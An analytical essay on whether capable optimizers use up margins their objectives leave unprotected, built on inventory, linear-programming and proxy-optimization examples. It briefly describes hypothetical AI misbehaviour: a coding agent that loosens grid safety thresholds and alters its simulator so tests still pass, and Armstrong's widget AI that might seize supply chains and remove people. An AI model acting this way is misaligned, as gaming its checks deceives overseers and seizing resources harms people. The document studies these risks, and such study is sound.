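# Whether capable optimizers consume every margin their objectives leave unprotected

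## Slack, objectives and the argument in outline

Mathematical optimization is the search for the best plan among all the permissible ones. Airlines use it to assign crews, grid operators to decide which power stations run, and manufacturers to set production and stock. The textbook chapter *Optimization and constraint* calls the quantity to be maximized or minimized the objective function. An optimizer is whatever carries out the search. It is usually a computer program, but a firm under competitive pressure or a learning algorithm can also be one, and much of the literature switches freely between these kinds of optimizer.

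Systems run in this way tend to have little slack. Stocks are low and timetables are tight, so a small disturbance can spread far. In *Engineers and Economists Prize Efficiency but Nature Favors Resilience*, the computer scientist Vardi (2021) blamed the pursuit of efficiency, which removes obstacles to fast, far-reaching transactions even though those obstacles also cushion shocks. Some writers go further and argue that the loss of slack is inevitable, because a strong enough optimizer will use up whatever its objective leaves unprotected. Others reply that people choose the objectives, and that a better choice would have preserved the slack.

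### A warehouse with two weeks of stock

Take a warehouse that ships ten units of a certain part every day and receives ten more by truck each morning. The managers keep 140 units in reserve, two weeks' worth. The part has never run short, and the worst delivery on record came one day late. The managers now install a planning program and set it to minimize cost. (The figures here are invented.)

The program's objective is cost. A constraint is a limit that any acceptable plan must respect, and this program has two: the reserve must fit on a shelf with 200 places, and the plan must fill every order when the program replays the delivery record against it. Slack is the amount of a resource or limit that a plan leaves unused, so a reserve of 140 units leaves a slack of 60 places on the shelf. A buffer is slack that absorbs shocks. The 140 units are a buffer because customers need none of them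 on an ordinary day but all of them when the trucks stop. The 60 empty places are slack but not a buffer, because they can't help fill orders during a stoppage.

A margin is how far a system operates from the point at which it fails. A warehouse that can go fourteen days without a delivery has a fourteen-day margin against a supply failure. Buffers such as stock are one way to provide a margin. A second supplier who could deliver overnight would also provide one, even if the warehouse held almost no stock.

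Each unit costs a dollar a week to hold. Ten units are enough to cover the one late truck on record, so the program cuts the reserve from 140 to 10 and saves $130 a week, about $6,800 a year. Thirteen of the fourteen days of stock were an unprotected margin, because the objective did not reward keeping them and no constraint required it.

Then a fire closes the supplier's factory for ten days. The program's model gave such a fire no probability, so it is an unmodeled contingency, a term that also covers events a model cannot represent. The old reserve would have lasted through the closure, but the new one lasts a day, and ninety orders go unfilled. If each lost order costs $200, the fire costs $18,000, more than two and a half years of savings. The warehouse has become fragile, meaning that a small or unforeseen departure from the planned conditions causes a large loss.

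The cut may still have been a sound decision. If factories like this one burn once in ten years, the average loss is $1,800 a year against savings of $6,800, and the managers did well. A sensible owner would sometimes choose a thin margin, and any criticism of optimization has to allow for that.

### Three kinds of optimization power

Optimization power is how far an optimizer can push its objective. "A stronger optimizer" can refer to any of three improvements, which can have quite different effects on the fourteen days.

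A more capable optimizer can search more widely. A clerk might compare a dozen reorder rules for a part, while a program can compare millions. If the objective counts only cost and the records stay the same, more searching can only bring the plan closer to the cheapest one, which has a small reserve.

The effect of better information is less predictable. A program whose model includes the supplier's fire history may restore stock if lost orders count as a cost. It may also reduce stock if the history is better than the managers feared.

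The third is a larger set of available actions. Suppose the managers also let the program cancel supply contracts. The backup supplier's retainer was previously a fixed expense outside the program's reach, but now the program can save money by cancelling it. This exposes a margin that was previously safe, even though the objective hasn't changed.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied search, actions and information one at a time in simulations. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. They trained each agent on a proxy, a simpler objective used in place of what people care about, and then scored its behavior on the fuller objective to get a true score. To vary search, they enlarged the agents' neural networks and lengthened training. To vary actions, they let simulated cars set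 their acceleration in finer steps, and the proxy score stayed roughly level while the true score fell. To vary information, they raised the rate of testing in a simulated epidemic, and the true score fell slightly, again with no clear gain on the proxy.

That last result is only weak evidence against the hope that information can protect margins. The extra tests gave the agent information about infections, which its proxy already counted. The proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions, which testing does not measure. By contrast, a planner who learns how often factories burn is learning about the danger the reserve was meant to cover.

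### The argument in four premises

The case for inevitability goes like this:

1. Every written objective omits something that matters.
2. The omitted margin can be turned into something the objective counts.
3. A strong enough optimizer finds the conversion.
4. The margin protected the system against events that nobody had modeled.

So the system becomes fragile, whatever objective its designers chose.

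The usual support for premise 1 is the difficulty of measurement. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes proxies that respond to only some of the features that determine how good an outcome is, typically because the rest are hard or impossible to measure. For example, people who care about their health count steps. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider preferences themselves too complex to codify. Economists who study incomplete contracts meet a similar limit, since agreements cannot provide for every event. But even if premise 1 is true, the argument reaches fragility only if the objective omits a margin. An objective might instead omit the look of the building, which matters to the staff but has nothing to do with surviving a fire.

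Premise 2, that the optimizer can convert the margin into something its objective rewards, is easy to overlook. The reserve stock meets this condition, since every unit removed saves a dollar a week. But suppose the warehouse also stands three meters above the nearest river. That height is a margin against floods, and the objective doesn't protect it either. The program leaves it alone because none of its available actions turns height into savings. If the program could move the business to a cheaper site on lower ground, it could trade the three meters for savings. The model that Neth examines, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020, assumes convertibility. Raising any feature uses up some of a limited budget, so lowering a neglected one always frees resources for the features that the proxy rewards. Stuart Russell's remark that optimizers often push unconstrained variables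 to extreme values relies on the same assumption.

Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example for premise 3. A utility company has a very capable coding agent maintain its grid software and rewards it for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do serious harm, because it would struggle to get any code change accepted. The argument is about strong optimizers because causing this kind of damage takes skill.

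Premise 4 concerns what the margin was for. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), a reference text, lists buffers among four attributes of resilience, along with agency, connectivity and diversity, and describes disruptions as increasingly hard to predict. Models often leave out the relevant events because a good buffer prevents the shortages that would show it was needed. If a planner finds no shortages in the warehouse's records, the two weeks of stock may be the reason.

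Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, describes a version of this trap in a model of a supply network. Firms in the model cannot substitute one input for another, suffer random shocks to productivity, and hold precautionary stocks. The economy absorbs the shocks when stocks are above a critical level, but below it shortages cascade and system-wide crises become inevitable. Just above the critical level, crises are still exponentially rare, so firms see little reason to hold costly inventories and are tempted to trim them further. The model is simplified, and Bouchaud acknowledges that the field has far more such narratives than hard evidence.

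### The case against the objective

On the rival view, the optimizer is not at fault. The managers asked for low cost and got it. They never mentioned fires or lost customers, and it is odd to blame a program for destroying something they left out of its objective.

The remedy is then to change the objective. Suppose the managers add $200 to the cost for every lost order and include a ten-day factory closure about once every three years. A unit of reserve costs $52 a year to hold and now saves an average of $67 a year, so the same program, with the same search and the same permitted actions, holds 100 units. *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) gives the general form of this calculation. A profit-maximizing producer chooses a level of robustness, for instance through redundant capacity, and the value of a supply relationship is proportional to (x − κ)/δ, where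 x is the expected surplus per period, κ is the cost of the robustness and δ is the chance of a disruption in each period. With a surplus of 10, a disruption chance of 5 percent and no spending on robustness, the ratio is 200. Spending 1 per period to lower the chance to 4 percent raises the ratio to 225. A producer who cares only about profit will therefore pay for redundancy until the next bit of safety costs more than it adds.

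Some of the support for this side comes from works that also warn that optimization removes redundancy. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* contains one of the plainest statements of the inevitability thesis, that optimization "tends to consume the very redundancy that would protect it". Yet Bouchaud also reports that enough diversification of suppliers can remove the fragile regime from the network model altogether, and he takes this as a hint that fragility is a design choice. *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics* (2010) likewise warns that optimization often eliminates redundancy, but adds that the choice of objective is somewhat arbitrary and that results can vary widely with it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Resolve the Conflict Between Efficiency and Resilience* concludes from studies of airlines that managers can have both efficiency and resilience if their performance measures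 reflect what customers care about and if they put buffers where they do the most good.

Margins may disappear partly because each firm optimizes its own objective rather than society's. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (2026) finds no single inventory level that is best for society once private incentives push each firm toward lean operation. A firm that cuts its stock keeps the savings and passes part of the risk to its customers. The firm's accounts leave out that part of the risk, which is a familiar omission from an objective.

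A defender of inevitability can answer that the new objective protects only against the events in the program's model. In the warehouse, the revised program holds 100 units where the managers used to hold 140. It dropped the last 40 because no event on its list lasts more than ten days, so a twelve-day closure would still leave twenty orders unfilled. Marklund and colleagues make the same point about their grid, where designers can patch any one failure after they have identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

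Perhaps the objective should reward distance from failure without listing the events that could cause it. Bouchaud proposes roughly this, a penalty for plans that cope poorly with small disturbances, errors in the model's numbers or extreme events. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can write such a penalty without leaving some other margin unprotected.

### A strong thesis and a weak one

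The claim that optimizers use up unprotected margins has a strong and a weak form. The strong thesis holds that for any objective anyone could write, a sufficiently powerful optimizer will use up every margin the objective leaves unprotected, making the system fragile. The weak thesis holds that most objectives written in practice leave many margins unprotected, and that optimizers use up many of these. Someone can accept the weak thesis and still believe that a careful designer would avoid the problem.

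Writers switch between the two. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, states that optimization "necessarily leads" to a fragile point. This sounds strong, but the review limits the claim to "many complex systems". It then recommends adding a measure of robustness to whatever welfare function regulators optimize, accepting somewhat worse results in ordinary times to keep the system well away from the fragile point. That advice would be pointless if the strong thesis were true of every objective.

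A lean warehouse that fails after a fire is poor evidence in this dispute, because both sides predict it. The strong thesis would gain support from a system whose owners had used good data and carefully written survival into the objective, but whose optimizer still ran down the margins their wording missed, and did so more completely as its power grew. The rival view would gain support if the same optimizer, at the same power, kept a margin under a new objective and then survived a shock that the people who wrote the objective had not anticipated. Surviving a shock they had anticipated would be much weaker evidence. The rival view would also gain support if planners with better information about rare dangers regularly chose larger buffers.

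Assessing the weak thesis requires counting real cases. Pan and colleagues provide a small count from simulations, in which they built nine flawed proxies and found that true performance dropped under five. They designed the proxies themselves, so we can't infer much from the proportion about how often objectives go wrong in business or engineering, but the results show that a flawed objective does not always lead to a bad outcome.

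Both sides can also explain away contrary evidence. Defenders of the strong thesis can attribute any surviving margin to an optimizer too weak to reach it, while defenders of the rival view can blame any failure on the wrong objective. A fair test would have to put the objective in writing and establish the optimizer's power beforehand, using a measure that does not depend on how much margin it later consumes.

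## When an optimizer uses up a margin and when it leaves it alone

Premise 2 is that an optimizer can turn an omitted margin into something its objective counts, and premise 3 is that a strong enough optimizer will find a way to do this. Linear programs are the simplest test of both. In a linear program, earnings and resource use rise in fixed proportion to each activity, so doubling output doubles the materials needed. Standard algorithms find the best plan exactly, so weak search cannot explain why a margin is left unused.

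### Thirty unused parts

Suppose a workshop earns $1 for each unit it makes. A unit takes one hour of crew time and half a spare part, and the workshop has 100 crew hours and 80 parts. The best plan is to make 100 units, which uses every crew hour but leaves 30 parts unused.

A constraint is binding when the plan uses everything the constraint allows. Here the limit on crew time binds, while the limit on parts has slack. The shadow price of a constraint is how much the best achievable objective would improve if the constraint were one unit looser. One more crew hour would allow one more unit, so crew time has a shadow price of $1. Parts have a shadow price of zero because 30 of them are already unused.

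The same holds in every linear program: at the optimum, a constraint with slack has a shadow price of zero. Mathematicians call this complementary slackness. UC San Diego's *Linear Programming Notes VI* explains shadow prices with the example of a buyer who offers to take over all of a firm's resources. In the workshop, the buyer would name a price for crew hours and a price for parts, high enough that the inputs to each unit bring in at least the $1 the unit would earn. By the duality theorem, the lowest such bid equals the most the workshop can earn from production, which is $100. The 100 crew hours and 50 parts needed to make 100 units already account for at least $100 of that bid. The other 30 parts must therefore add nothing to it, so the price of a part is zero.

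A zero price applies only to the unused part of a stock. In the UC San Diego notes, a firm that holds 100 units of a resource and uses 90 would give ten away, but losing any more would disrupt production. In the workshop, a thief could take 30 parts without affecting output, and each part taken after that would reduce output by two units, or $2. Those 30 parts are a margin against theft or a faulty batch, and the optimizer leaves them alone even though its objective doesn't protect them, so the claim that optimizers consume every unprotected margin is false as it stands.

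The same is true of larger problems. University of Washington's *Lecture 13* gives an example in which a factory makes four types of computer chip from four limited resources. The most profitable plan earns $145,000 and uses up the wafers, the lamination time and the testing time. It leaves 50 of the 600 hours of etching time unused, and the shadow price of etching time is zero.

### What makes the parts disappear

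If the workshop can also sell parts at $0.10 each, the best plan still makes 100 units, but it sells all 30 leftover parts and earns $103. The algorithm, the resources and the goal of earning money are the same as before, and the only change is the option to sell parts.

Planners routinely test whether a new activity belongs in the plan by valuing the resources it would use at their shadow prices and subtracting what it would earn. LINDO Systems' *Analyzing Solutions*, a guide to optimization software, calls the result the activity's reduced cost. Jensen and Bard explain in *Sensitivity Analysis* that the activity enters the plan if its reduced cost is negative, and that otherwise the optimum doesn't change.

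Selling a part earns $0.10 and uses one part, valued at zero, so it enters the plan. It would also enter at a tenth of a cent, and the workshop would then give up its whole reserve for three cents. A small gain can use up a large margin because the calculation gives the margin no value. An activity that also needs a binding resource has to earn more than that resource could earn elsewhere. For example, a repair job that takes one part and three minutes of crew time has to earn more than the five cents the crew could earn in that time by making units.

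This makes premise 2 precise. Under the conversion condition, an optimizer uses up an unprotected margin only if some available action turns it into a net gain on the objective. The action need not be a sale. If the manager found another 60 crew hours, the workshop would make 160 units and use all 80 parts. The parts were spare only because crew time ran out first, and managers who want more output naturally look for ways around that limit.

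This changes how premise 3 should be read. A faster algorithm would return the same plan for the same linear program, so extra computing power alone would not use up the 30 parts. A more capable optimizer might, because it finds more outlets for them. It may have more actions available or notice a buyer whom a clerk would have missed.

Still, a new outlet for one resource can leave more of another unused, even though it never lowers the best achievable profit. In the University of Washington example, the first type of chip isn't worth making at its current price of $39, but the lecture's figures imply that it would be above $54. Just above that price, the best plan is to make ten batches of it and stop making the fourth type. The new mix needs less etching, so idle etching time doubles from 50 hours to 100.

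### Russell's remark and its source

The best-known version of premise 2 comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

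The remark comes from a discussion on Edge, a website where scientists debate one another's ideas. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, had argued that the mythology around artificial intelligence does more harm than the algorithms, and that the physical danger lies in devices such as armed drones, whatever controls them. Edge's editor, John Brockman, invited replies of up to 500 words, including Russell's. Russell probably wrote his reply some days after Lanier's essay, which is dated 14 November 2014, because *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dated 18 November, mentions it only in an update. A collection of quotations mistakenly gives the remark the same date as Lanier's essay. Russell supported his point with old stories rather than a proof.

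The word "often" in Russell's remark is important. The workshop's objective ignores the number of parts left on the shelf. That number stays at 30 while the parts can't be sold, and drops to zero, the lowest possible value, once they can. Russell's remark is right only about the second case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which proves a version of the remark, also covers only cases like the second.

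The remark is partly true even without a sale, because if a linear program has a unique best plan, that plan is at a corner of the permitted region. At a corner, at least as many limits bind as there are activities to choose, but these limits include the rule that no activity can fall below zero. The chip factory has four activities and four binding limits. Three are exhausted resources, and the fourth is the zero output of the first chip. The plan is therefore extreme in four respects, but it still leaves some etching time unused.

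MIRI also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's line that an AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else". The last words state the conversion condition. MIRI's example is a machine built to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, which would do best to turn all available resources into computers. A machine that can rearrange any kind of matter can put almost everything to use, so premise 2 holds almost without exception. The workshop's program can only schedule production and sell parts, so it has no way to use most of the world's resources.

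### Armstrong's widgets

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* that Russell's remark is "not immediately obvious". He imagined a widget-making AI with five possible policies. Conventional production yields 10 widgets, efficient production 15, and innovative methods 30. Dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the world yields 10⁶⁰. An AI told to make as many widgets as possible would take over the world. But an AI told to make 15 could apparently use the efficient method and leave everything else alone.

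The workshop shows why this is plausible. If the program's goal is to make exactly 60 units, it needs 60 crew hours and 30 parts, and the other 40 hours and 50 parts have no use. An offer to buy the spare parts makes no difference, because money no longer counts toward the goal and no action can improve on a plan that hits the target exactly.

Armstrong then argued that this safety disappears when output is uncertain. Suppose the AI's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, so that it loses points for missing the target in either direction. Its expected score is then

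−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

where E[v] is average output and Var(v) is the variance, a measure of how widely output scatters around that average. The efficient method takes care of the second term by averaging 15. The first term still rewards any reduction in scatter. If the efficient method has a variance of 4, its expected score is −4, and the AI would do better with a method that always produced 15.5, which scores −0.25. (These last figures are invented.) Armstrong suggested that an AI in this position might build excess capacity, take control of its supply chains, and remove any people who might get in the way. A modest target for output has become an extreme target for variance.

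The excess capacity in this story is a buffer. Armstrong's AI surrounds its widget count with protection and takes what it needs from everyone else, so an optimizer can push a variable to an extreme without running on thin margins. The objective determines which margins the optimizer increases and which it uses up. If the workshop's program had to produce 60 units with a crew that sometimes falls ill, it would keep its 40 spare hours in reserve, but it might well trade the 50 parts for something that made 60 units more certain, such as a backup generator.

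The available actions determine how extreme the result gets. A scheduling program can add inspections or overtime, but it can't seize a supplier. A takeover attempt that might fail would also add variance. Giving the AI a target range instead of a single number would remove the penalty for ordinary variation, but the AI could still gain by making output less likely to leave the range. Armstrong's argument shows that a moderate target doesn't guarantee a moderate plan, but it doesn't show that every target leads to a takeover.

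A reader of *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* asked why the objective shouldn't simply include every variable, some of them with low weights. Another replied that nobody can yet express everything people care about in mathematics or code. Even for variables that can be expressed, low weights protect less than they seem to. If the workshop's objective adds $0.05 for each part kept, the optimizer will still sell all 30 at $0.10 each. A weight of $0.20 would keep them all, but only until someone offered more, so the designer has to guess the best offer the optimizer will ever find.

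### Margins that cost nothing to keep

Suppose the workshop can't sell its spare parts but can throw them away for free. It earns $100 however many of the 30 it keeps, so its objective doesn't determine whether it keeps the margin.

*Spontaneous Reaction Silencing in Metabolic Optimization* (2009), a study of why chemical reactions in cells shut down when growth is optimal, proves that for almost every linear objective that has a best plan, the best plan is unique and lies at a corner of the permitted region. The exception is an objective that points at right angles to an edge of the region, in which case all plans along that edge tie. The workshop is such an exception, because its objective doesn't change along the edge that runs from scrapping nothing to scrapping everything.

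The algorithm then determines how many parts the workshop keeps, without assessing how many it should keep. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, so it would keep all the parts or none of them, depending on where it started. Methods that travel through the interior of the region usually stop somewhere along the edge.

Ties are more common in practice than the theorem suggests, because it covers all possible objectives and people don't choose theirs at random. They typically write down a few things they care about and give everything else a weight of exactly zero, which creates ties. But a very small change to the objective can break a tie. With a benefit of a tenth of a cent for each part kept, the optimizer would keep all 30, and with a storage charge of a tenth of a cent, it would scrap them all.

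Designers can break a tie in favor of the margin without reducing earnings. They run the program once to find the highest possible earnings, then again to find which of the plans that earn that much keeps the most spare parts. The workshop keeps its 30 parts and its $100. But the second run only chooses among equally profitable plans, so if a buyer offers even a tenth of a cent per part, the program will sell the spare parts.

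The warehouse's height above the river costs nothing to maintain, but most buffers that organizations keep do cost money. Stock takes up space, backup generators need servicing, and spare staff draw wages. If the objective counts those costs and the plan can avoid them, cutting the buffer is itself an outlet. Even when parts merely rust or go missing, a shadow price of zero means that the optimizer has no reason to pay for replacements. Premise 2 therefore holds for most buffers that somebody has to pay for, although it is false of margins in general.

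## Proofs that what the objective omits is driven down

The workshop kept its 30 spare parts only because it could not turn them into anything its objective counted. No margin would have that protection if giving up a little of one good thing always made room for a little more of any other. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) builds a model on this assumption and proves that optimization in it drives down the things an objective leaves out.

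### Attributes, lower bounds and a shared limit

The model describes the state of the world as a list of numbers called attributes. People want more of every attribute, and each has a lower bound. A state is feasible if its cost does not exceed a fixed limit, and the cost rises whenever any attribute rises. At the limit, no attribute can rise unless another falls.

True utility measures how good a state is for people, and it rises with every attribute. The optimizer receives a proxy that rises with some attributes and ignores the rest, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call "unmentioned". They let the optimizer take any path through the feasible states, provided that the proxy eventually gets as high as it can.

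Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends videos or posts. Its four attributes are ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and true utility is their sum. The squares of the four may add up to no more than 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. When the researchers ran the optimization, true utility rose at first, leveled off and then fell below its starting value. The same happened with every other pair of attributes.

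The best possible feed scores 5 each for revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being, a total of 20. Suppose the service starts with invented scores of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, the optimizer may well pass through the best feed, but the proxy is only 10 there. The optimizer can increase the proxy to 14.1 by raising revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and cutting diversity and well-being to zero. The total is then also 14.1, lower than at the start.

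### Why unmentioned attributes end at their lower bounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 generalizes the example: if the optimization converges to some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the process has settled in a state where diversity is above its lower bound. Reducing diversity slightly doesn't change the proxy, which doesn't depend on diversity, but it lowers the cost, because cost increases with every attribute. Since cost changes continuously, ad revenue can then increase by a small amount without pushing the cost over its limit, and this raises the proxy. The original state therefore did not maximize the proxy, so the process could not have settled there. The same reasoning applies to every other attribute the proxy omits.

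This argument does not depend on the rate of exchange. The optimizer will give up a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, just as the workshop would sell its whole reserve for three cents. The proof doesn't use true utility either. Neth points out that the theorem therefore covers even a proxy made of things people do not value at all, such as one chosen because it used to correlate with something they do value.

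The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that cost rises with every attribute, which is the conversion condition applied to all attributes at once. The workshop's unsaleable parts violate this assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Theorem 1 also does not establish whether anyone is worse off. In one of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y may not exceed 5. If neither x nor y can fall below zero, the optimizer drives x to zero and y to 5, which is also the best outcome for people.

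### When the damage has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the damage can become arbitrarily large. For any given level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and within the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds, must be compact. A compact set includes its own edges and does not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the given level.

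Theorem 2 states that this condition holds for every level of utility if and only if, for every proxy that omits an attribute and every level of utility, however low, optimizing the proxy will eventually bring true utility down to that level when the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough.

When compactness holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if three conditions are met: utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute; the marginal cost of raising an attribute stays above some positive minimum; and the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows.

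The recommendation example shows a decline, but the damage is limited. The square of diversity is smallest at zero, so pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. When the proxy is revenue plus engagement, the total ends at 14.1 even if the lower bounds are far below zero.

### Neth's two objections

Neth's main example has two attributes, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below zero, true utility is x + y, and the limit is

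2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only x drives y to zero and raises x to about 4.25, so the total falls to about 4.25.

Starting from (3, 3), where the total is 6, the optimization lowers the total. At first x can rise to about 3.58 without reducing y, because the starting state uses only 16 of the 20 units allowed. After that, y has to fall. At (4, 2) the total is back to 6, and raising x by the last quarter of a unit reduces y from 2 to 0. Starting from (2, 2), where the total is 4, the same optimization raises the total slightly.

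Compactness holds in this example, so it doesn't distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if the lower bound is low enough. If y could fall to −10, x would rise only slightly further, to 4.32, and the total would drop to about −5.7. Neth's first objection is that real lower bounds may not be that low.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. If utility can never fall below some level, every state is at least that good, so the set in the condition includes every state whose cost is within the limit. That set extends downward forever, so it is not compact. But a bounded utility function can produce the same failure. Neth squeezes x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve, which leaves the ranking of states unchanged. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and optimizing the proxy still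 leads away from it to a corner. The objection matters for businesses because the shareholders of a limited company can lose only what they put in.

Neth proposes two replacements for compactness:

- **Minimal Balance:** every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps at least one unmentioned attribute above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state that puts it at its lower bound is worse than the start.

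Given Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that optimizing the proxy misses the best outcome, and Actual Balance implies that it leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). A state with y at zero can total at most 4.25, which is less than the total of 6 at (3, 3) but more than the total of 4 at the other starting point. Neither condition requires unbounded utility.

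Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion. Theorem 1 already shows that the attribute ends up at its lower bound, and Actual Balance adds that this is worse than the starting point, whatever else has improved. It therefore needs support in each case. Neth defends it by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is often a reason for the way things are. This is plausible for a reserve that managers built up after a bad winter, but less so for stock that accumulated because nobody was tracking it.

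### Changing the proxy along the way

These losses come from optimizing one fixed proxy indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can avoid them if the optimizer can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, because any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then an equal gain in true utility.

People can also update the proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that currently add the most utility per unit of cost. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, y has four times the sensitivity of x. A proxy that counts only y would raise utility until x and y were both 3.32, at which point people should stop the optimizer.

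This guarantee requires that the optimizer change the world slowly compared with the updates and never waste resources. A wasteful optimizer might destroy a large amount of an unmentioned attribute for almost no gain, in which case the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get their best result by combining the two methods. If the proxy always covers the most and least sensitive attributes while the rest stay constant, the process converges to the best state for people.

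Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and its sensitivity, but people use a proxy because measurement is difficult. Neth prefers early stopping, which requires only knowing whether things are getting better or worse. Even that is hard to know about a buffer. Every warehouse report would have shown lower costs and no unfilled orders until the supplier's factory burned down.

### Optimizers of increasing power

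The simplest model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) has no shared limit and represents optimization power as a number, k. The optimizer starts with a probability for each state of the world and shifts probability toward states with high ratings under its value function. At k = 0 it changes nothing. As k increases, the average rating never falls. As k grows without limit, the average approaches the highest possible rating, and almost all the probability ends up on states rated close to it. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each state's starting probability by e raised to k times its rating, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

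Cross and colleagues suppose that developers can't copy human values exactly but can test whether a value function is similar to them. A value function passes the test if it disagrees with human values in at most a fraction β of all states. It is catastrophic if average human value falls to its lowest possible level as k grows, regardless of the starting probabilities and the optimizer used.

They illustrate this with a railway junction where two trains approach two switches.

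| Outcome | Human value | Faulty value function |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The faulty function is wrong about one outcome in four, so it passes the test if β is at least 1/4. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the Boltzmann optimizer's chance of causing a crash is 25 percent at k = 0, 31 percent at k = 1, 70 percent at k = 10 and more than 99 percent at k = 50.

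More generally, in a finite world of N states where people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic function can pass the test unless β is below 1/N, and then only an exact copy of human values passes. The proof takes human values and changes the rating of the worst state to 1. If people rate m states as perfect and use at least three different ratings, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/N, because a catastrophic function must also be wrong about every perfect state, or some optimizer could settle on one of them. A junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings, so if none is perfect, the test would have to exclude error rates of about 0.1 percent. In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough, because the error can be an arbitrarily narrow spike. Marklund and colleagues reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion by bounding how much information about human preferences a safe proxy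 must contain.

Cross and colleagues address only whether a catastrophic function exists, not how likely training is to produce one, and they concede that their spike is not a natural error. In a blog post about the work, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, Cross adds that a test limiting the size of the disagreement in every state would exclude the worst functions. If no rating at the junction could be off by more than 0.1, the crash would score at most 0.1 and going straight at least 0.8. Cross doubts that anyone could enforce such a limit everywhere. In the paper, Cross and colleagues instead favor designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose from a top-scoring fraction of actions.

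The junction example supports the premise that objectives contain errors, but not the premise that optimizers convert margins into gains. Crashing the trains frees no time or money for anything else, and the optimizer chooses it only because it scores highest under the faulty objective function.

### Including the margin but giving it the wrong weight

Cross and colleagues' result on tradeoffs is more relevant to buffers. Here the proxy includes every attribute people care about and rises with each of them, but the rate at which it trades one off against another may be wrong. The result concerns states on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the range of feasible attributes is bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to the worst state on the frontier. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant, and its value function counts both meals served and customer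 satisfaction. Some value functions of this type lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

The result covers only some proxies. In Neth's example, if the proxy counts both x and y but gives x twice the weight it should have, the optimizer stops at about (3.74, 2.74), where the total is 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. It gives up y completely only if x has at least nineteen times the weight of y. Each further unit of x takes away more y than the last, so a rough weight preserves most of y. In the workshop, by contrast, the price of a part was constant, so any given weight saved either all of the parts or none. A designer can therefore value a margin less precisely when reducing it gets harder as less remains.

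### Attributes that help each other, and optimizers that stop early

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that all attributes compete, which is often false. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes how economists distinguish tasks that are substitutes, where effort on one makes effort on the other harder, from complements, where it makes it easier. Some buffers are complements to output. For example, a spare delivery van may reduce breakdowns by letting a firm service its other vehicles on time. An optimizer that counts only deliveries would keep that van, although it might still sell a second spare that didn't affect deliveries.

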